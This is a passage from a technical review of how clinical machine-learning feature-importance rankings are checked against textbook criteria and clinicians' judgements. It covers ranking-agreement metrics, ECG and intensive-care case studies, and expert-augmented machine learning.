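Kendall's tau compares two rankings one pair of features at a time:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

*C* is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, *D* the number they put in opposite orders, and *n* the number of features. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose one model ranks glucose, body-mass index, age, blood pressure and smoking in that order, and another swaps the first two and the last two. Eight of the ten pairs agree and two disagree, so tau is 0.6. Spearman's correlation has the same range but is calculated from how far each feature moves. It is 0.8 for the same two lists, so a tau from one paper is not comparable with a Spearman figure from another.

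Both measures give the bottom of the list as much weight as the top. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), a study outside medicine, reports Spearman correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 between different models' SHAP rankings of 47 features. The correlations were high because most features had little importance in every model, even though the most important features differed substantially between models.

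Top-*k* overlap ignores everything below position *k*. Its usual form, the Jaccard index, divides the number of features in both top-*k* sets by the number in either, so two top fives with four features in common score 4/6, or 0.67. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) considers every depth but gives more weight to the top:

$$RBO = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

Here *A_d* is the share of the top *d* features that the two lists have in common, and *p*, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weights fall. The table compares the measures on two rankings of 117 features that differ by one swap.

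| Features that change places | Kendall's tau | Top-5 overlap | RBO (*p* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.9997 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Fifth and sixth | 0.9997 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports the same contrast in repeated SHAP calculations, where RBO was less sensitive than top-*k* overlap to features entering or leaving the top of the list. Measuring the distance between SHAP values could miss changes in both the order of features and which ones make the top of the list, since a tiny change in value can reorder features that are almost tied.

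A textbook usually supplies a reference list without an order, so none of these measures fits it exactly. (If experts have ranked the features too, researchers can use delta rank, the difference between the two positions.) Mehari, Sundar and colleagues (2023), in *ECG Feature Importance Rankings*, used a weighted top-*n* score instead. A match in first place earns *n* points, a match in second place *n* − 1, and so on down to 1. Dividing by the maximum gives a score out of 100:

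$$\text{score} = \frac{200}{n(n+1)}\sum_{r\,\in\,\text{matches}} (n + 1 - r)$$

With *n* = 5, matches at positions 1, 2 and 4 give 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 of 15 points, or a score of 73 out of 100. Three matches at positions 3, 4 and 5 would give a score of 40. The average score of a random ranking is the percentage of all features that are on the list, which is 6 if the list contains 7 of 117 features.

### Twenty methods and three heart conditions

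An ECG records the heart's electrical activity from 12 viewpoints, called leads. Each beat produces a small P wave as the upper chambers activate, a tall QRS complex as the lower chambers (the ventricles) activate, and a T wave as the ventricles recover. Mehari's team chose three conditions that disturb this sequence. In first-degree atrioventricular (AV) block, the signal takes too long to reach the ventricles. Cardiologists diagnose it from one feature, a PR interval (the time from the P wave to the QRS complex) above 200 milliseconds. In right bundle branch block, the signal pathway on the right side of the ventricles fails. The textbook used in the study lists seven features for this condition, including a QRS complex longer than 120 milliseconds. In left bundle branch block, the pathway on the left side fails, and the textbook lists 14 features.

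The records came from PTB-XL, a public ECG collection. Software measured more than 772 features in each record, and the team kept the 117 that a cardiologist would typically consider. Each condition had its own dataset of 1,072 to 1,592 records, half from patients with the condition and half from healthy people.

Twelve of the 20 ranking methods came from applying permutation importance, SHAP and LIME to each of four models: a random forest, boosted trees, logistic regression and a neural network. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one patient and uses that model's coefficients as importances. Three methods used a model's own internal measure, such as Gini importance. The remaining five ranked features without a model. One of them, the chi-square test, checks each feature separately for an association with the diagnosis.

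For the revised version, which a journal accepted in 2024, Mehari and colleagues ran each method five times and reported averages. The figures below come from that version unless stated otherwise. The models labelled at least 94% of test records correctly for AV block, 98% for right bundle branch block and 100% for left bundle branch block, so inaccurate models cannot explain poor agreement with the textbook.

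All 20 methods ranked the PR interval first for AV block. In the 2023 version, two methods ranked it lower. A Gaussian process (a flexible statistical model) put it second, and LIME on the neural network put it third. The measured PR interval did not always fit the diagnosis. It was 200 milliseconds or less in 236 of the 796 AV-block records, presumably because the software marked the waves differently from the cardiologists who made the diagnoses.

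The methods differed much more on the other two conditions. The table gives the top-five scores, averaged over the four models for the three methods that worked on every model. In the last column, 28 features that correlate with the textbook ones also count as correct.

| Ranking method | Right block, 7 features | Left block, 14 features | Left block, 14 + 28 correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 75 | 29 | 83 |
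| LIME | 58 | 26 | 71 |
| Permutation importance | 35 | 17 | 26 |
| Random forest, Gini importance | 79 | 31 | 97 |
| Logistic regression, coefficients | 93 | 33 | 60 |
| Gaussian process | 60 | 60 | 67 |
| Chi-square test | 87 | 33 | 100 |
| Each feature's own AUROC | 73 | 33 | 80 |
| ReliefF | 60 | 13 | 93 |
| MRMR | 33 | 33 | 73 |
| Neighbourhood component analysis | 33 | 40 | 40 |
| Random order (expected) | 6 | 12 | 36 |

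No method performed best for every diagnosis. Logistic regression coefficients performed best for right bundle branch block but were mediocre for left bundle branch block. MRMR avoids features that repeat information in those already selected, so it was likely to do badly against a list of overlapping signs.

Of the three methods used on every model, permutation importance scored worst, and for left bundle branch block with correlated features it scored lower than a random order would. Ties may be part of the reason. When a model is perfectly accurate and many features carry the same information, shuffling one of them may not change any diagnosis, and its importance is then zero. The software still has to list the tied features in some order. One feature with no signal ranked 56th under all four models in every run, which is hard to explain unless the order among ties was fixed in advance.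 The result is therefore weak evidence against permutation importance for harder diagnoses, where shuffling a feature does cause errors.

### Where features without a signal end up

For each condition, Mehari and colleagues also tracked the two features that were individually worst at separating patients from healthy people, with AUROCs of almost exactly 0.5. A good ranking should usually put them near position 117. For right bundle branch block, the chi-square test ranked them 116th and 117th, and SHAP on the random forest ranked them 112th and 115th. The Gaussian process ranked them third and fourth, and permutation importance on the neural network ranked one of them first.

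LIME's results changed greatly between the two versions of the study. In the 2023 version, LIME placed the two features between positions 2 and 23 for right bundle branch block, and the team concluded that it handled such features poorly. In the revised version, it placed them between positions 109 and 114, and the team recommended it alongside SHAP. The new positions did not vary over the five runs, so LIME's random sampling is an unlikely cause. A change in the code or in the choice of records is more plausible, and either would mean that the evaluation of a method can depend on details most readers never see.

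A feature with a low AUROC may still be useful as a suppressor, like age in the blood-pressure example. The placement test works best when a method puts a low-AUROC feature at the very top of the list for a diagnosis with clear signs, because suppression is a less likely explanation there.

### The T wave in left bundle branch block

Most methods scored 33 or less on the textbook features for left bundle branch block. A ranking gets 33 if its first feature matches and the next four do not. The usual match was QRS duration, which 17 of the 20 methods put in the top five. In the 2023 version, random forest with SHAP scored 33 on textbook features and a perfect 100 when correlated features also counted. The revised average was 94, with a standard deviation of 7.

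Part of the low score comes from the reference list. The textbook describes a notched or single-peaked QRS complex in four leads, and the team translated this shape into 12 separate wave heights, which evidently describe a notch poorly. Two of those heights, the R wave in lead I and a second R wave in lead V6, are the features that the team had identified as carrying no signal, so a ranking that correctly puts them last cannot match those two entries on the list.

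The rest comes from the T wave. Twelve methods ranked its shape in lead I among the top five features, and 10 ranked its shape in lead V6 there, although the textbook criteria concern only the QRS complex. In these leads, 99% of healthy people had a single upright T wave. In lead I, 72% of patients with the block had an inverted T wave, and 24% had one that dipped before it rose.

The ranking methods did not make an error here. T-wave shape in lead I reaches an AUROC of 0.97 on its own, so an accurate model is likely to use it. It is best described as a substitute for the textbook signs, produced by the same block. Ventricles that activate late and by an abnormal route also recover abnormally, and T-wave shape in lead I correlates with QRS duration at −0.82. Cardiologists have long known that the T wave usually points away from the QRS complex in this condition. A short list of diagnostic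 criteria leaves this out because doctors can make the diagnosis without it.

The study compared patients who had left bundle branch block with healthy people only. Its ranking of T-wave shape was correct for that comparison, but doctors face the harder task of telling the block from other heart conditions. T-wave shape may be less useful for that, because nearly half the study's patients with first-degree AV block also had abnormal T waves in lead I. *Multi-Class ECG Feature Importance Rankings*, a 2022 follow-up by Aston, Mehari and colleagues, compared each condition with all the other classes together. T-wave shape was then no longer among the five most common top features for left bundle branch block, and the slope of the segment before the T wave took its place in three leads.

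Accepting correlated features makes the score fairer to a model that uses one of several equivalent measurements, but it requires a cutoff. The team chose a correlation of at least 0.7, positive or negative. This excluded the S wave in lead V2, whose correlation with the textbook sign, the S wave in the neighbouring lead V1, was 0.67. A more serious weakness is that the rule can also accept proxies, such as a hospital ward code that tracks a genuine symptom, so someone with medical knowledge has to check each accepted feature.

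### Rankings from less accurate models

Few clinical models are as accurate as the ones in the ECG study. In the simulations by Lee and colleagues, removing patients scrambled a ranking and removing features did not, and they offer a probabilistic explanation. A model can learn that one feature matters more than another only from patients for whom the choice between the two decides the diagnosis. With yes-or-no features, it needs at least one such patient who has only the first feature and at least one who has only the second. If *d* patients are decisive in this way, and each feature is present in half of them independently, the chance of having both kinds is

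$$g_d = 1 - 2\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^d + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^d$$

This comes to 56% for 5 decisive patients, 89% for 10 and 99% for 20. Removing patients reduces *d*, but removing other features leaves the share of decisive patients roughly unchanged. Few patients are decisive between features of similar importance, so the order of those features becomes unreliable first.

Accuracy can be a misleading guide to how well a model ranks features. In one pair of simulated models, the first was trained on only 10 patients and had an AUROC of 0.68. The second had plenty of patients but only 10 features, and it separated neighbouring features more clearly despite a lower AUROC of 0.62. Lee and colleagues suggest reducing the number of patients and checking the AUROC. If it holds steady under small cuts and falls only under large ones, the model probably lacks informative features rather than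 patients, and its ranking may still be usable.

This advice rests mainly on simulated data with independent features. The true order was unknown for the six real datasets, so rankings were compared with the one from the full dataset. This comparison measures whether a ranking changes, but a ranking can stay the same and still be wrong.

### How often methods disagree

Studies from 2026 report everything from close agreement to none. *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning*, a study of thyroid nodules, found close agreement when it compared the coefficients of a logistic regression with SHAP rankings from a random forest and from boosted trees. The Spearman correlations were 0.71 and 0.77, and all three approaches ranked the same six features highest, led by microcalcifications, a recognised warning sign of thyroid cancer.

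Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, found almost no agreement among SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. SHAP ranked high blood pressure first of 12 features, LIME ranked it eighth and permutation importance ranked it last. The correlation between the SHAP and permutation rankings was −0.46. With 12 features, a correlation must exceed about 0.58 in size to be statistically significant, and none of the three pairwise correlations did. The paper gives its highest correlation as 0.11 in one place and 0.24 in another, so its numbers are at best preliminary.

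It explains more convincingly why HbA1c, one of the blood tests that define diabetes, had a permutation importance near zero. The team had merged two sources, and the larger one, a telephone survey, contained no HbA1c measurements. They filled the gaps, about 72% of the training records, with the median value. Shuffling a column that is mostly one constant changes very little, so the score was low. A clinician could easily have concluded that the model was flawed, when most patients had no HbA1c measurement.

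Agreement between methods can also be weaker support than it seems. *Machine learning models for risk prediction of diabetic retinopathy* compared SHAP with three other rankings, found correlations between 0.4 and 0.6, and treated this as support for features that included blood type. But two of the other rankings, one from factor analysis and one based on how much each feature varies, do not use the diagnosis, so their agreement with SHAP is little evidence that the features are related to retinopathy.

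Rankings may also differ because the models are of different types. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examined models that make the same predictions and attributed their differences in feature importance to the model family, such as linear or tree-based. Changing the model and the ranking method together therefore makes it impossible to tell which one changed a feature's rank.

### How stable a ranking is

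Caraker and colleagues tested the stability of SHAP rankings on a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. They trained 50 boosted-tree models on different random splits of the patients and called a pair unstable if its SHAP order reversed in more than 10% of comparisons. By this standard, 37% of pairs were unstable. When they kept the patients fixed and changed only the random seed, 23% were unstable, so much of the instability came from the training procedure.

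Stability also depended on the ranking method. In a direct comparison, 91% of pairs were unstable under permutation importance and 41% under SHAP. Rankings from neural networks were less stable than those from trees, with 87% of pairs unstable under SHAP. To check how much of this was noise in the SHAP calculation, the values were recalculated 20 times for a single network, and only 11% of pairs were unstable. Correlation between two features was not enough to make their order unstable. Mean tumour area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but differ clearly in importance, and their order reversed only 2% of the time.

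Averaging over more models stabilizes rankings more slowly than the usual advice to use 25 implies. The order of the two most interchangeable features still reversed in 30% of comparisons between averages over 25 models. It never reversed between averages over 50, but the team had only 50 models, so those averages probably all contained the same ones.

Other medical datasets show similar changes at the top of the ranking. In *RoSHAP* (2026), the three most important genes for classifying cancers changed with the split between training and test patients. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) examined the members of an ensemble trained on data from the Framingham heart study. One member ranked the two blood-pressure measurements first and second, and a cardiologist who saw only that ranking would probably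 have approved of it, but some other members ranked them at the bottom.

Rankings can also be very stable, especially with few features or many patients. Syed, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Distance-Based Ensemble Framework with SHAP Analysis*, reported an average Kendall's tau of 0.92 and 0.88 for the top five features in two diabetes datasets, with glucose and body-mass index always first and second. They compared the five rounds of a cross-validation, and some of the stability comes from overlap, because any two training sets share three quarters of their patients. *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort* found a median above 0.9 for a version of tau that gives more weight to the top of the list.

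Stability does not make a ranking correct. Oka and Takefuji (2026), in *Revisiting AI Interpretability in Precision Oncology*, ranked 1,936 molecular features of 705 breast cancers, removed the top feature and ranked the rest again. A method passed only if the next 19 features kept exactly the same order. Random forests, boosted trees and the lasso all failed. Ranking features by their correlation with survival passed, as did ranking them by how much they vary between patients. Both methods score each feature separately, so removing one cannot change the order of the rest, and they were bound to pass. Ranking by variation does not use survival at all, so a ranking can be perfectly stable without containing any information about the outcome. *Urinary extracellular vesicle microRNA profiles and prostate cancer biopsy outcome* reports 27 molecular probes that were selected in all five training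 sets, but their importance on held-out patients varied, and the paper rightly does not treat their recurrence as proof of biological relevance.

### What to check before blaming the model

A clinical team that finds an implausible feature near the top can test the ranking with the data and software it already has:

- Rank the same fitted model with both SHAP and permutation importance. Where they disagree about a feature, look for missing values that somebody filled in and for ties at zero.
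- Add several columns of random numbers before training. Real features that rank no higher than these columns have no demonstrated importance.
- Retrain at least 25 times on resampled patients, and again on fixed patients with new random seeds. Report each feature's range of positions and the top-*k* overlap, because a correlation over the whole list can hide changes at the top.
- Group features whose correlation exceeds 0.5 in either direction, the threshold that Caraker and colleagues suggest, and report the importance of each group as a whole.
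- Score the ranking against the reference list with and without correlated features, and put the score of a random order beside each result. Ask a clinician whether each correlated feature measures the same thing as the listed one or merely stands in for it.
- Repeat the ranking with patients who have similar diseases as the comparison group, if the model will have to tell those diseases apart.

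## Studies that set clinicians' rankings against the model's

Few conditions have signs as well documented as those of a bundle branch block. For many predictions, such as which intensive-care patients will die, textbooks don't specify how much each feature should count, so researchers ask clinicians. The simplest approach is to have them rank the features, but a feature is hard to judge on its own. A doctor may find a slow heart rate reassuring in one patient and alarming in another. In expert-augmented machine learning, researchers avoid this problem by asking clinicians about small groups of patients.

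### How expert-augmented machine learning works

Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*. It has five steps:

1. Analysts fit boosted trees to patient records and turn each path through a tree into an if-then rule, such as "older than 75, systolic blood pressure below 80 and coma score below 10".
2. They treat every rule as a yes-or-no feature and use the lasso to keep the most useful ones. Each remaining rule defines a subgroup of patients.
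3. Clinicians see the typical values in the subgroup beside those of all patients, and rate the subgroup's risk on a five-point scale from "highly decrease" to "highly increase". They do not see how many patients in the subgroup died.
4. Analysts rank the rules twice, by the observed death rate and by the clinicians' average rating. The difference between a rule's two positions is its delta rank.
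5. They refit the model, either penalising rules with a large delta rank or dropping them.

Both rankings run from lowest to highest risk, and delta rank is a subgroup's position in the data-based ranking minus its position in the clinicians' ranking. A delta rank of −40 therefore means that clinicians ranked the subgroup's risk 40 places too high, based on its patients' outcomes.

In the penalised ("soft") version, the new model minimises

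$$\sum_{i} L\Big(y_i,\; c_0+\sum_{k} c_k r_{ik}\Big)+\lambda\sum_{k}\frac{|\Delta_k|}{s_k}\,|c_k|$$

The first term is the usual prediction error, where $y_i$ is the outcome of patient *i*, $r_{ik}$ is 1 if that patient fits rule *k* and 0 if not, and $c_k$ is the weight of the rule. The second term penalizes weight on rules that clinicians dispute. $\Delta_k$ is the delta rank, and $s_k$ is the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings, which is large when they disagree among themselves. A delta rank of 40 adds a penalty of 80 per unit of weight if $s_k$ is 0.5, but only 40 if it is 1. The analyst sets λ higher the more they trust the clinicians over the data. At zero the clinicians' ratings have no effect, and at very high values only rules with a delta rank of zero stay in the model.

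Gennatas and colleagues also describe a gentler penalty, whose denominator is $s_k$ plus four times the largest $s$ of any rule, so disagreement among the clinicians can change the extra penalty by at most a quarter. The "hard" version simply drops every rule whose delta rank exceeds a limit.

Delta rank measures differences in position rather than in risk, so when many rules have similar death rates, a trivial difference in risk can move a rule many places. The rating scale is also coarse. Fifteen clinicians using five options can produce only 61 different averages, so a list of 126 rules has to contain ties. A large delta rank is a reason to look at a rule, but the death rates show how large the difference in risk is.

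### Fifteen clinicians and 126 rules

The first study used MIMIC-II, a public database of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital from 2001 to 2008. Gennatas and colleagues predicted death in hospital for 24,508 patients from 17 features that common intensive-care scores use, such as age, heart rate, blood urea and level of consciousness. The lasso kept 126 rules, and the resulting model reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on held-out patients, compared with 67.3% for a random forest, so the rule format did not reduce accuracy here.

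Fifteen hospital and intensive-care doctors in San Francisco then rated all 126 rules, taking 41 minutes each on average. That is about ten hours of expert time in total, far less than reviewing 24,508 patients one by one would take. When the team sorted the rules into five groups by the doctors' ratings, the observed death rate rose from each group to the next. So the doctors were broadly right, and the exceptions were worth investigating. The team examined the six most discordant rules in each direction:

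| Number of rules | Patients described | Clinicians' estimate | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Lower heart rate, reduced consciousness | Too high | Unclear, though miscoded coma scores may contribute |
| 2 | Old age, otherwise stable | Too high | Clinicians overrated age, or missing values misled them |
| 1 | Very low coma score | Too high | Miscoded data |
| 4 | High blood urea or bilirubin | Too low | Clinicians underrated these tests |
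| 2 | High oxygen ratio | Too low | The ratio was a proxy for a breathing tube |

### The coma score and the oxygen ratio

The Glasgow Coma Scale runs from 3 (no response) to 15 (fully alert), and a score of 8 or less normally means a patient is gravely ill. One rule selected patients in that range, and its delta rank was −43 because they died much less often than the doctors expected. This happened because the database gave the lowest possible score to patients with breathing tubes, whose responses staff cannot assess in the usual way. The group that maintains the database confirmed this.

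MIMIC-II did not record who was intubated, so Gennatas and colleagues reconstructed the same group from a later release, MIMIC-III. Among patients with a score below 8, 28% of the 1,236 who were not intubated died, compared with 19% of the 6,493 who were. Intubated patients made up 84% of the group and lowered its death rate to about 20%. The miscoding had gone largely unnoticed, although the database had more than 10,000 citations by the end of 2018.

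The oxygen ratio is the oxygen pressure in a patient's arterial blood divided by the share of oxygen in the air they breathe. A high value means that the lungs are working well, and the doctors rated patients with high values as low-risk. Patients selected by two of the rules died more often than the doctors expected. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the analysts had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. The two rules selected patients with values above about 337 and 342, so they left out everyone whose ratio had never been measured. Of the patients with a missing ratio, 94% had no breathing tube, while 60% of those with a measured ratio had one.

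A rule that appeared to select patients with healthy lungs thus also selected patients whose doctors had taken arterial blood, and most of those patients were on a ventilator. Among patients above the lower cutoff, 4.6% of those who were not intubated died, compared with 13% of those who were. The lower rate fits the doctors' view. A model could also predict intubation from the other features with 97% accuracy.

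An ordinary comparison of rankings would have missed this fault, because the oxygen ratio came first both in the random forest the team trained to predict death and in the one they trained to predict the doctors' ratings. The doctors were thinking of lung function, while the model predicting death used the ratio largely to identify intubated patients. This is a real case of the problem in the earlier glucose example, where a model used only whether somebody had ordered the test. The rules exposed the fault because they included a cutoff and a direction, and because the doctors gave their estimates before learning the death rate.

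### Dropping the disputed rules

Gennatas and colleagues sorted the rules by the size of their delta rank and removed them in stages, most disputed first. They trained on 70% of the MIMIC-II patients and tested each version on three groups:

- On the other 30% of MIMIC-II, every removal lowered the AUROC. The lasso had chosen the rules because they worked in this data, so removing any of them cost accuracy.
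- On the same patients in MIMIC-III, whose maintainers had rebuilt many of the variables from the raw records, removing the most disputed rules raised the AUROC.
- On new patients treated between 2008 and 2012, after the hospital had changed its record software, removing them also raised it.

But performance on the later data fell again when only the 53 rules with the best agreement remained, because the model had become too simple.

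Removing disputed rules also reduced the number of patients needed for training. A model limited to the better-supported rules stopped improving at about 400 patients, while a model with all the rules needed about 800. But the advantage disappeared when the team both trained and tested the models on MIMIC-III. The clinicians' ratings helped only when something had changed between the training data and the test data.

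This makes the method hard to tune. An analyst who chooses λ by cross-validation within one hospital will usually get zero, since expert ratings rarely help on data with the same quirks as the training set. Choosing λ properly requires a second dataset, ideally from another institution, and a third for the final test. The first study had only one hospital, and it used its later data to show the benefit rather than to choose the cutoff in advance.

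### A smaller gain in children's intensive care

Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with two hospitals in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*. Extubation means taking out the breathing tube. Taking it out too early can force doctors to put it back, while waiting too long exposes a child to lung injury and infection. The data covered 1,436 intubations in 1,092 children, divided into 56,378 four-hour windows. For each window, the model predicted whether the child would be successfully extubated 12 hours later.

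The lasso kept 46 of 96 rules, which 25 clinicians rated in a median of 20 minutes. The clinicians were 12 senior doctors, 7 doctors in specialist training, 4 nurses and 2 respiratory therapists. Their average ratings explained 66% of the variation in the observed success rates. The team divided each delta rank by the standard deviation of the ratings, then removed the rules with the most extreme results.

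| Model | AUROC, same unit | AUROC, other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| All 46 rules | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| Soft penalty | 0.812 | 0.796 |
| 1 rule dropped | 0.814 | 0.797 |
| 3 rules dropped | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| 5 rules dropped | 0.813 | 0.797 |
| 7 rules dropped | 0.810 | 0.797 |
| 10 rules dropped | 0.808 | 0.795 |
| 11 rules dropped | 0.808 | 0.796 |

As in the first study, removing rules slightly reduced performance on familiar data and slightly improved it elsewhere, and the gain shrank as more rules were removed. The best external result was 0.007 above the original model (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.013), or about seven more correctly ordered pairs of windows in every 1,000. Digitale and colleagues say this difference is unlikely to matter clinically, and suggest that the two hospitals' patients were too similar to produce a larger one. Both units belong to the same academic health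 system and use the same record software.

Even this gain may not come entirely from the clinicians' ratings. The team had no separate dataset for choosing how many rules to drop, so 0.799 is the best of seven results on the test data. They also refitted the expert-adjusted models with ridge regression, which shrinks weights differently from the lasso, but did not compare them with a ridge model that left out the ratings. Most of the improvement was already present after they dropped one rule. Repeatedly dropping three rules at random would show how often random choices perform as well, but neither this study nor the first reports such a control.

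The search for faulty data found no major problems this time. The most disputed rule described children who had been intubated for only 12 hours and were slightly less sedated than average. None of them was successfully extubated in the training data, so the rule ranked last of 46, but the clinicians placed it fourth from the top. Digitale and colleagues suspect that clinicians may have taken "12 hours" to mean that the child was ready for extubation after 12 hours, when it meant only that 12 hours had passed. However, 20% of such children in the internal test set and 40% at the other hospital were successfully extubated, so the rate of zero in the training data was also too low.

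### Letting experts rewrite the rules

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave clinicians a larger role in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*. They built a bedside alarm that uses heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen saturation to predict dangerous drops in blood pressure or oxygen within three hours. A random forest trained in Guangzhou supplied 3,198 rules, and the lasso cut them to 389. Three experts scored each rule from 1 (poor fit with clinical knowledge) to 3 (strong fit). The team removed rules that scored 1 and were also among the least accurate third. That criterion could remove at most 130 rules, but 209 were removed, leaving 180. Some of the other removed rules were presumably contradictory, since the team also excluded rules in which the same vital sign was both rising and falling.

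A panel of 15 experts then changed or added conditions in the surviving rules by majority vote, and a computer search reset the cutoffs. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct and is high only when both are high. On internal test data, the F1 score rose from 0.48 for the random forest to 0.52 after the lasso and 0.56 after the experts' work.

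On American patients from MIMIC-III, the final expert system had an F1 score of 0.53. The random forest scored 0.46 at its default threshold and 0.48 at the threshold that gave its best F1 score in Guangzhou. The expert system detected 1,045 of 2,529 events (41%), and more than 70% of its alarms were correct. With the tuned threshold, the random forest detected 1,109 events, but its F1 score implies that only about 53% of its alarms were correct. Its median warning time was 40 minutes, compared with 20 for the expert system. A ward that already has too many alarms might prefer the expert system, unless it needs the longer warning to prepare.

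These results are weaker evidence about expert judgement than the delta-rank studies are. The panel could see the patients behind each alarm in the training set, so its approval of the final rules is not an independent finding. Pruning, rewriting and new cutoffs all contributed to the difference from the random forest, and the external comparison does not separate their effects.

### Ranking the features directly

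Asking clinicians to score individual features is quicker, but the results are harder to interpret. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the Need for Intensive Care in Children With Pneumonia*, used 8,464 hospital admissions in Taiwan to predict which children would need intensive care within a day. Their random forest reached an AUROC of 0.987. Three specialists in children's infections, with between 5 and more than 20 years of experience, scored each feature's importance on a five-point scale, and the team compared their average ranking with the model's SHAP ranking.

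| Position | Model | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lowest pulse rate | Immunodeficiency |
| 2 | Peak body temperature | Lowest oxygen saturation |
| 3 | Age | Solid tumour |
| 4 | Lowest diastolic blood pressure | Respiratory disease |
| 5 | Cardiovascular disease | Cardiovascular disease |

The two top tens shared three features: cardiovascular disease, neuropsychological disease and lowest systolic blood pressure. The model had up to 41 features, and two unrelated top tens drawn from 41 would share 2.4 features on average, and three or more 46% of the time. The overlap is therefore no evidence of agreement, though Liu and colleagues present it as support for the model. It also does not show that the model is wrong.

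The disagreement over immunodeficiency and tumours, which the model ranked very low, is more informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that doctors treat children with these conditions early and intensively, which keeps some of them out of intensive care. If so, the low ranking accurately reflects who was transferred, even though the doctors were right about the danger, as with asthma in the pneumonia model described earlier. Another possible reason is that both conditions are rare, and SHAP rankings tend to place rare features low. Since a ranking cannot distinguish the two explanations, it would help to compare predicted and actual transfers among the children with immunodeficiency.

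In a COVID-19 dataset, an expert ranking did worse than a random one. In *Comparing Humans and Algorithms in Feature Ranking*, Hanselle, Kornowicz and colleagues (2023) studied 696 patients, 9% of whom tested positive, with 11 yes-or-no features. They built checklists that use one feature at a time and update the probability of infection after each. One checklist followed a score that medical experts had agreed on without using this data. Its first two features were contact with an infected person and respiratory symptoms, and its predictions were worse after using both than before using any features.

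Contact with an infected person had a slightly negative correlation with infection in this group. Hanselle and colleagues suggest that people who knew of a contact came for a test even when they felt well, while others came because they were ill. The experts knew how the virus spreads but not why patients had come to the clinic. Their checklist was also at a disadvantage because its points were fixed and always positive, while the computer could set the points for every other checklist, including the random one.

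The result changed when the team kept only a fifth of the training data, about 93 patients and eight infections. The expert checklist then had a lower expected cost of errors than the data-driven one from the third question onward. By the end, even a random order did slightly better than the data-driven order, which had been fitted to chance patterns in the few cases available. Expert rankings are therefore most useful when data are scarce, because a model's own ranking is least reliable then.

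### When the experts are wrong

Delta rank shows where the doctors and the model disagree, but not which of them is wrong. In the first study, four of the twelve most discordant rules involved high blood urea or high bilirubin, and the doctors had rated those patients as safer than the data showed. Gennatas and colleagues cite earlier research that links both tests to death in intensive care, so the doctors were probably wrong. Two of these rules also required a fairly good coma score, which may have reassured the doctors.

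The doctors also overrated the danger of old age. Two rules describing patients older than about 74 with no major problems in their other readings had delta ranks of −48 and −44. The team concluded that old age does not necessarily raise the risk of death in intensive care if a patient's physiology is otherwise sound, and that doctors might need training on this.

This conclusion is less secure than the one about urea. In both rules, the median oxygen ratio was 332.6, the value the analysts had used to fill in missing results. Many of these older patients had evidently never had the test, and nearly all patients without it were breathing without a tube. The doctors saw what looked like a real, moderately good reading and could not know that it indicated a patient whom colleagues had considered stable. Admission decisions could have a similar effect if intensive-care units accept very old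 patients only when they have a good chance of recovery. The doctors may therefore be right about age in general, even if they were wrong about the patients in this database.

The hard version of the method drops a disputed rule whether the clinicians or the model is wrong. It therefore removes the urea rules, which carry sound information, along with the oxygen rules, which reflect artefacts. Performance on later data still improved, so dropping the rules was worthwhile overall in that study. An analyst who investigates each disputed rule can do better by repairing the coma scores, recording intubation and keeping urea.

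Experts also disagree with each other. When Digitale and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the senior doctors' ratings, 3 of the 11 most disputed rules changed. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (2026) asked eight clinicians to sort 30 patients, described in written cases, into three risk classes defined by European guidelines. Individual clinicians' agreement with the reference answers, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. A reference list from one clinician could therefore be excellent or almost useless, and finding out which would require asking several more clinicians.

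Kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree, because it also falls when almost all answers are the same. Two raters who each independently prefer the first of two options 90% of the time will agree on 82% of cases but have a kappa of 0. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) may be an example. Clinicians compared pairs of written explanations of a model's predictions, and kappa was 0.04 for the quality of the reasoning, 0.18 for usefulness and −0.06 for faithfulness to the model. Yet on faithfulness, the majority preferred the same type of explanation in 42 of 50 pairs. The clinicians' overall preference was fairly clear, but their judgments of individual pairs were too inconsistent to rely on.

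Dividing delta rank by the spread of the clinicians' ratings accounts for disagreement among them but amplifies the effect of errors they share. In the extubation study, the clinicians' ranking differed from the data's by 9 places on one rule and 22 on another, yet the first rule received the larger adjusted score (31 against 21) because the clinicians were almost unanimous about it. If they agreed because they had all learned the same misconception, the method penalises a correct rule most heavily. Digitale and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which no statistic based on the ratings alone can detect.

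### Language models as a source of expectations

Recruiting 15 or 25 clinicians for every model is slow, so some researchers ask a large language model what to expect. They can save the question and the answer before anyone sees the ranking, which is an advantage for a reference list. *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors* (2026) contains a prompt that asks for an importance score between 0.1 and 1 for each named feature, to use as a starting assumption in a statistical model. *Large language models as synthetic clinical experts to inform longitudinal rare-disease modeling* (2026) is closer to the rule-rating task, since it gives the language model a patient's clinical profile and makes it choose between two clinical labels.

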